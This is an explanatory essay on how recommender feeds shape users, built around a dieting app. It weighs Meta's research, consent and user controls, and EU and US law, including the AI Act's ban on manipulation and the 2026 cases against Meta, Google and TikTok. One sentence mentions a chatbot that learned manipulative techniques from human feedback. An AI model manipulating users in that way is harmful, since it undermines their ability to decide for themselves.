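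"With impunity" is also a matter of degree. Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general shows that American states can impose some limits. Aytac replies that legal rules are often vague, that companies apply them at their own discretion, and that the law lags behind the technology. All this is true, but a company still has less arbitrary power if it has to defend its decisions to a regulator.

### Learning about oneself from a feed

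Brown argues that recommenders can also help people to be authentic, because authenticity takes self-understanding as well as agreement between first- and second-order desires. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations raised a question that she could then answer for herself, much as a perceptive friend's remark might.

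People can also draw the wrong conclusion. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she sees less of her conservative relatives. If the app chose those posts because of her neighbourhood, she has damaged her family relationships to overcome a trait she doesn't have. The woman in the dieting example might likewise decide that 40 videos a day prove she is obsessed with her weight. The explanation "People like you watched this" wouldn't correct her, because she would need to know how those people are like her.

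Brown wants recommenders to offer explanations and give users more control, but he recognizes that control has a drawback. If House had told Spotify exactly what to play, she probably wouldn't have asked for the playlist that made her wonder. He suggests that an app could point out a pattern and ask whether the user wants more of it. In the dieting example, the company would have learned more from asking such a question in the second week than from another month of pauses.

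### What can be said for the platforms

As Benn and Lazar acknowledge, people couldn't find much on the internet without software that selects what to show them. Free services also reach people who couldn't afford to pay, and users report benefits. Facebook's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) describes a survey that covered twelve problems, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues. For every problem except body image, teenage girls who had it were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than that it made it worse. These are self-reports published by a company under attack, but they suggest that the app does some good. They don't justify every feature, because the app may make some girls less lonely while making others feel worse about their bodies.

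Aytac adds that a new option can make people dependent on whoever provides it. A loan gives the borrower choices he didn't have before, but it can also give the lender power over him. So platforms may still dominate ordinary people even though they have let them reach large audiences.

Another defence is that no environment is free of influence. Supermarkets and friends affect our choices too, often without giving us reasons. Graff answers that a feed is wrong only if it leaves people substantially worse at running their lives than their ordinary surroundings do. He thinks feeds probably do this, because they can detect and target individual weaknesses. Whether he is right depends on evidence, but even if he is wrong, the defence only answers someone who demands choices free of all influence. It doesn't excuse a company that could easily have offered a less harmful feed. The fact that supermarkets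 sell diet books doesn't justify showing dieting videos to people who have asked not to see them.

Users can also learn to steer these systems, although Brown notes that their theories of how feeds work are often wrong. In steering a system, users may also be adapting to it. Hamilton describes a teenager who changes how she behaves so that Snapchat will rank her higher among a friend's friends, which means the ranking is also influencing her friendship.

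### Consent and user controls

Consent defeats a complaint only if the person consented to what she is complaining about. By opening an account, the woman may have agreed to a ranked feed, but she didn't agree to one that hinders her recovery. Aytac adds that agreement means little when users would lose a lot by leaving and have few real alternatives.

Users also cannot consent on each other's behalf. Benn and Lazar point out that a company can infer something sensitive about one person only because it has trained its model on data about many others. Suppose thousands of users tell an app that they have an eating disorder. The app might then recognise their viewing pattern in someone who has told nobody, so her refusal to disclose it protects her very little. Hamilton observes that even people who delete their accounts have to live under politicians whom other users helped to elect.

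Controls are a better answer than consent at sign-up, because they let someone object to a particular effect once she has noticed it. Hamilton counts "not interested" buttons as a small amount of "antipower", Pettit's word for the ability to check those who have power over you. Brown reports that many users see little value in the controls they have now, but this doesn't prove that they are content. When Allcott and colleagues offered people optional time limits and guided them through the set-up, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Low use of a control is therefore weak evidence of consent, especially if the control is hard to find or does little.

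Explanations help with only part of the problem. Graff imagines an app telling Alice that her activity suggests an interest in livelier evenings. She could then consider whether that is a good reason to buy the tickets, which helps with his first condition. But the explanation wouldn't remind her about French. The app could do that only if it knew her plans, which she might reasonably prefer to keep private.

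A more ambitious proposal is "middleware", outside services that would rank a platform's posts instead of the platform's own algorithm. This would take more power from the company than a settings menu can, because the company wouldn't write the options. Aytac worries that if everyone chose a private filter, citizens would have less in common and find it harder to act together, so he prefers collective democratic control. His objection is serious for political news but weak for dieting videos, because nobody else needs a vote on how many of those the woman sees. A working control of her own would deal with most of her complaint.

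### When nobody meant it to happen

A company can be responsible for an unintended effect if it should have foreseen the effect or carried on after learning about it. Instagram shows how the first situation can lead to the second. According to a document published by the US House of Representatives (2021), internal research from March 2020 included a warning that the app's Explore page, where an algorithm chooses the content, could send users deep into harmful content.

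Meta later studied a case very close to the dieting example. *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens* (2025), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, describes the internal study, in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year and sampled what they saw over three months. Posts that dwelt on bodies or disordered eating made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

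The researchers stressed that they couldn't tell whether the posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers looked for them. That uncertainty matters a great deal for whether Instagram harmed them, but less for what Meta should have done next. Its own advisers had already urged it to limit this material, and it now knew that vulnerable teenagers were getting three times as much. Even if they were looking for it, the company had good reason to test what happened when it showed them less. Meta said the study proved its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see.

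Meta has a point that if we blame companies only for what they know, their safest course is not to do research. Companies should therefore also answer for what they would have learned from a reasonable study, and get some credit for doing one if they act on the results.

How much a company must do also depends on what it would lose by making the change. Instagram accepted a tiny drop in the time users spent in the feed for its "See more" button. If the dieting app could return the woman to 10 videos a day with a similar loss, it would have little excuse for refusing. A much larger loss would be a better excuse, unless most of the lost time came from people who were watching against their own judgement.

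Dividing the blame within a company is harder. Graff cites the point that an organisation may be able to foresee a harm that no individual in it could reasonably have foreseen. At the dieting app, an engineer knows the share weight, a support worker reads complaints from people in recovery, and a researcher has the survey results. Perhaps none of them is much to blame if they never see each other's work. The executives are to blame if they set things up so that the complaints never reach anyone who can change the ranking. An engineer who has read the complaints and could change the weight, but leaves it alone, shares the blame with them.

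Advertisers usually know less than the platform. A company that buys space for its diet plan can't see who is in recovery and doesn't control how many dieting videos surround its advertisement. It becomes responsible if it asks to reach people who feel like failures, or keeps buying after learning that the platform finds such people for it. The platform remains just as responsible, because it built the means of finding these people and could switch it off. The makers of the videos are responsible for any false claims in them, but not for one woman seeing 40 in a day.

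Courts have begun to assign legal responsibility too. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for damaging the mental health of a young woman who says she got hooked on their platforms in childhood. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

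## Finding the legal rule that applies

The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and Google liable was applying the law of negligence, so it didn't have to decide whether the companies had manipulated anyone. Legal categories often don't match the philosophical ones, and modulation has no legal category of its own. An investigator therefore has to check what conduct each rule covers, whom it protects and what a claimant must prove.

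### Pressure on consumers

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 comes closest to the test for coercion. Article 8 prohibits aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence. The practice must significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, or be likely to, and so lead him to a "transactional decision" he wouldn't otherwise have taken. The Directive specifies that coercion includes physical force but doesn't otherwise define it. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits his ability to make an informed decision. Undue influence therefore combines pressure with damage to deliberation, which the philosophical tests treat separately.

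Article 9 lists factors that courts must weigh. One is a threat to do something the trader can't legally do, which resembles Wertheimer's moral baseline. Another is a disproportionate obstacle to ending a contract, which could cover a cancellation process like Amazon's.

The Directive protects consumers, not businesses. The cookery teacher and the hotel owner were the clearest victims of coercion in the earlier examples, but both were trading, so neither could rely on the Directive.

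The dieting app puts no pressure on the woman, so its feed is not an aggressive practice. Article 5 is more promising. It prohibits practices that fall short of the care expected of an honest trader and materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. She pays the app nothing, but lawyers now treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). She would still have to show that the feed keeps ordinary users watching when they would otherwise stop.

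### Interfaces and feeds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DSA's examples are about how a platform presents choices, such as asking repeatedly for a decision the user has already made. It is less clear that a ranking counts as a manipulative interface when it only changes which videos appear.

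Article 25 applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that the 2005 Directive or EU data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. The dieting app could comply by stating that it favours videos people are likely to finish. The woman would learn that her viewing affects what the app recommends, but not that it had increased her dieting videos from 10 a day to 40.

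Article 38 is more useful to her because it requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. If she chose that version, her pauses would no longer affect her feed, so the rule comes close to a right to opt out of modulation. But the platform can leave the profiled feed on by default, and she would have to give up personalised cooking videos to stop seeing the dieting ones.

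### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Besides showing that someone supplied or used an AI system, which is easy here, a claim has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
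2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) explain how it reads these elements. They don't bind the courts.

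The claim about the dieting feed is most likely to fail on the technique. The woman can see every video, so nothing is subliminal, and the app has told her nothing false. The claim therefore depends on showing that the technique is "purposefully manipulative". The guidelines don't require the company to have intended to manipulate anyone. A system can qualify if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, as the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did. But the guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when they are based on transparent algorithms and on users' own preferences and controls. A model that merely predicts which videos she will finish probably isn't manipulative enough. Klenk counts indifference to her reasons as manipulation, but the Act requires more. The app's defence would be weaker if its controls did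 nothing.

Material distortion is also difficult to prove. The guidelines borrow this idea from consumer law, where the effect has to be substantial. She finishes many more dieting videos than before, but mostly just because the feed shows her more of them. She would have to prove that the feed made her worse at deciding what to watch. Since the Article also covers distortion of the behaviour of "a group of persons", a randomised experiment might help her even if it couldn't identify which users the feed had affected.

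The third element is hard to apply to gradual influence. Over six weeks she made thousands of tiny decisions to watch or skip. Her lawyer would do better to pick a larger decision, such as abandoning her recovery plan, but would then have to show that she would have kept to the plan without the feed.

The Act can still cover harm that develops slowly, because recital 29, part of its explanatory preamble, includes harms that accumulate over time. A relapse into an eating disorder would surely be significant. But it would be difficult to show that TikTok caused the relapse, because researchers haven't established whether sustained use of TikTok makes eating disorders worse. If she is trying to lose weight and the videos help her, she has no claim.

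Article 5(1)(b) may fit the case of the woman in recovery better. It prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It doesn't require a manipulative technique. A long-lasting eating disorder might count as a disability, and a teenager could rely on her age. The guidelines give the example of a game that studies children's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

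It's unclear whether the dieting feed "exploits" her disorder, because the app's records don't distinguish her from someone who enjoys diet advice. Proof that staff knew about users like her would make her case much stronger. The list of vulnerabilities is also short. It doesn't include gullibility, and the guidelines don't normally count loneliness, since anyone may experience it. A companion app that took advantage of lonely adults might have to be challenged under Article 5(1)(a) instead.

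### The case against TikTok

The European Commission is already pursuing a case very similar to the dieting example, but under other parts of the DSA. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to users' mental health. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of content, such as videos about body image, the more of it TikTok recommends.

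According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission gave the example of someone who repeatedly watches weight-loss videos, which the system "interprets [...] as positive signs of interest". Almost exactly this happened to the woman in the earlier example. Loupia (2026) reports in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that pressing "not interested" under such a video may not stop others from appearing.

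The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly or did too little about it. It doesn't need to find a deceptive act or trace one user's relapse to her feed. TikTok told the legal news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see (quoted in Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). TikTok can still respond to the findings before the Commission decides.

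The Commission had already made preliminary findings against TikTok over children's safety and addictive design. In the addictive design finding, issued in February 2026, it objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it thought could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that the fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the addictive design finding "categorically false" and promised to fight it.

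### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation to replace the 2005 Directive. The proposal carries over the existing rules on aggressive practices and adds new ones on manipulative interfaces and addictive design. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it before it becomes law, and it would apply only twelve months after entering into force. Until then, the 2005 Directive still applies.

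The proposal would extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader that sells to consumers online. It would also ban ten designs outright, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing something. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The proposal would help the woman in recovery in two ways. It states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, so she wouldn't have to argue that it is. It would also let authorities judge a practice from the standpoint of people with a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement, which an eating disorder might well be. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, thinks vulnerability is more ordinary than that, because exhaustion or loneliness can change how anybody responds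 to commercial pressure. The proposal would probably exclude most people who are merely tired, because their circumstances wouldn't be grave enough.

Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners. She also worries that a company could use an off switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation.

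Her first worry is partly empirical. People did use the optional time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, though with help setting them up. Turning off autoplay would give the woman in the dieting example places to stop, but if the ranking stayed on, a fifth of the videos would still be about dieting.

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) report in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposed law on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television.

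ITIF is right that the label sounds more medical than the evidence allows, but a consumer law doesn't need a diagnosis. Economists have measured how far people exceed their own plans without diagnosing anyone. The comparison with books is a better objection, since somebody has to decide what counts as excessive. But a novel's next chapter doesn't change according to where the reader paused, so a definition that required feedback could exclude books.

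### Deceptive interfaces in American law

The FTC has no statute specifically about manipulation. It mostly relies on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. That Act requires online sellers of subscriptions to show the terms before taking payment details, get informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC's case against Amazon over Prime was largely about these duties.

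In 2022 the games company Epic agreed to pay $245 million over confusing buttons in Fortnite that led players to buy things by accident, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Such cases are strong because the FTC can point to a screen, a charge and a customer who didn't want the purchase. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a broader FTC rule on cancelling subscriptions, finding that the agency had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits.

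The dieting feed contains no misleading screen, so the FTC would have to argue that it is unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test doesn't require deception or a single bad decision, so in principle it suits gradual influence. But the company would reply that she could have closed the app. The FTC's policy since 1980 has also been that emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, although health risks can.

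### Addictive feeds for minors

Some American states have gone further for children. California's SB 976, signed in 2024, prohibits companies from giving a user they know to be a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The definition covers feeds that select or rank other users' posts based on information associated with the user or her device, with exceptions such as posts she has specifically asked for. The law does not require proof that a feed deceived or harmed her. Of the rules considered here, this is the closest to a rule against modulation itself, and it uses a similar test, since it would generally allow a feed of followed accounts in order of posting. From January 2027, the text of the law extends the ban to anyone the company has not reasonably determined to be an adult.

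NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand for the time being, but blocked a requirement to limit, by default, minors' ability to see how many likes a post has. The court thought that whether a personalised feed expresses anything depends on the facts of each algorithm, and that NetChoice had not provided enough of those facts. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own challenges that November.

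Those facts matter because of an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as protected speech, but did not decide whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". A company that defends its feed as a neutral response to users' behaviour may therefore weaken its free speech claim.

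New York passed a similar law in 2024, but it does not take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the detailed rules she proposed in September 2025.

### What the 2026 trials decided

American platforms have long relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that mostly protects them from liability for what their users post. The young woman in the Los Angeles case avoided it by suing over the platforms' design, including infinite scroll and autoplay. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger, and awarded her $6 million. On Meta's appeal, a higher court may still decide that the line between design and content was drawn in the wrong place.

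The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children and ordered it to pay $375 million under a state consumer law. The case was based on what Meta had told the public, so it shows little about whether a feed is unlawful when its owner describes it honestly.

The Los Angeles verdict is more relevant to the dieting feed because negligence doesn't require a deceptive act and the injury can build up over years. But the claimant must prove that the design was a substantial cause of her own injury, which is hard with any feed. The verdict also doesn't bind juries in the many similar cases. Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general changes its product for many more teenagers, but it creates no rule for other companies.

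### Whether gradual influence escapes

*Beyond possessive agency* argues that European and British laws wrongly treat the user as a self-contained person who acts on a platform from outside. In this view, she has her agency unless someone takes it from her through deception, subliminal messages or targeting her as a member of a vulnerable group. Special protection for children fits the same view, since it implies that adults can look after themselves. The paper focuses on people in distress, such as someone wondering whether to stop taking antidepressants. Her pauses and searches combine with the recommender's experiments to lead her somewhere that neither she nor the recommender had chosen. It argues that transparency is unlikely to help, because there is no fixed rule to disclose.

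Part of this argument assumes that recommenders predict engagement with more than 90% accuracy, leaving almost no gap between prediction and behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's estimate of how rarely users engage with recommended posts. But the legal criticism doesn't depend on such high accuracy. Even a weak recommender can influence someone in steps that no rule about a single impaired decision will cover, and Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has this weakness.

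The criticism applies much less to the DSA's risk duties, which cover the recommender and its likely effects across the population. The Commission can therefore act without finding the moment at which one user lost her agency. Dittmer, whose article draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok, considers this focus on design the Act's great achievement. She thinks its great weakness is slow enforcement, because regulators start from the platforms' own reports and must then prove them inadequate. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view on rabbit holes.

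Apple, Google and TikTok have told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their claim has some merit for very large platforms, although TikTok is contesting the Commission's attempt to use that law against it. Other users' protection depends heavily on their age, their country and the size of the app.

| User of the dieting app | Most promising rule | Main obstacle |
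|---|---|---|
| Adult in the EU, very large platform | DSA risk assessment and mitigation | Only slow public enforcement, with the outcome against TikTok still open |
| Adult in the EU, smaller app | The 2005 Directive, or Article 5(1)(b) if her disorder counts as a disability | Proving that the feed distorted behaviour |
| Teenager in California | SB 976 | A parent can consent, and the companies are challenging the law |
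| Adult in the United States | Negligence | Proving that the design caused her injury |

The gap is widest in the second and fourth rows. An adult whose feed gradually pulls her away from her own plans, without making her ill or losing her money, has little basis for a lawsuit in either place. Dittmer proposes binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet, including a standard that feeds be built on preferences users have expressly stated. Under that standard, the woman could ask for five dieting videos a day, and the company would have to prove that it showed her five.
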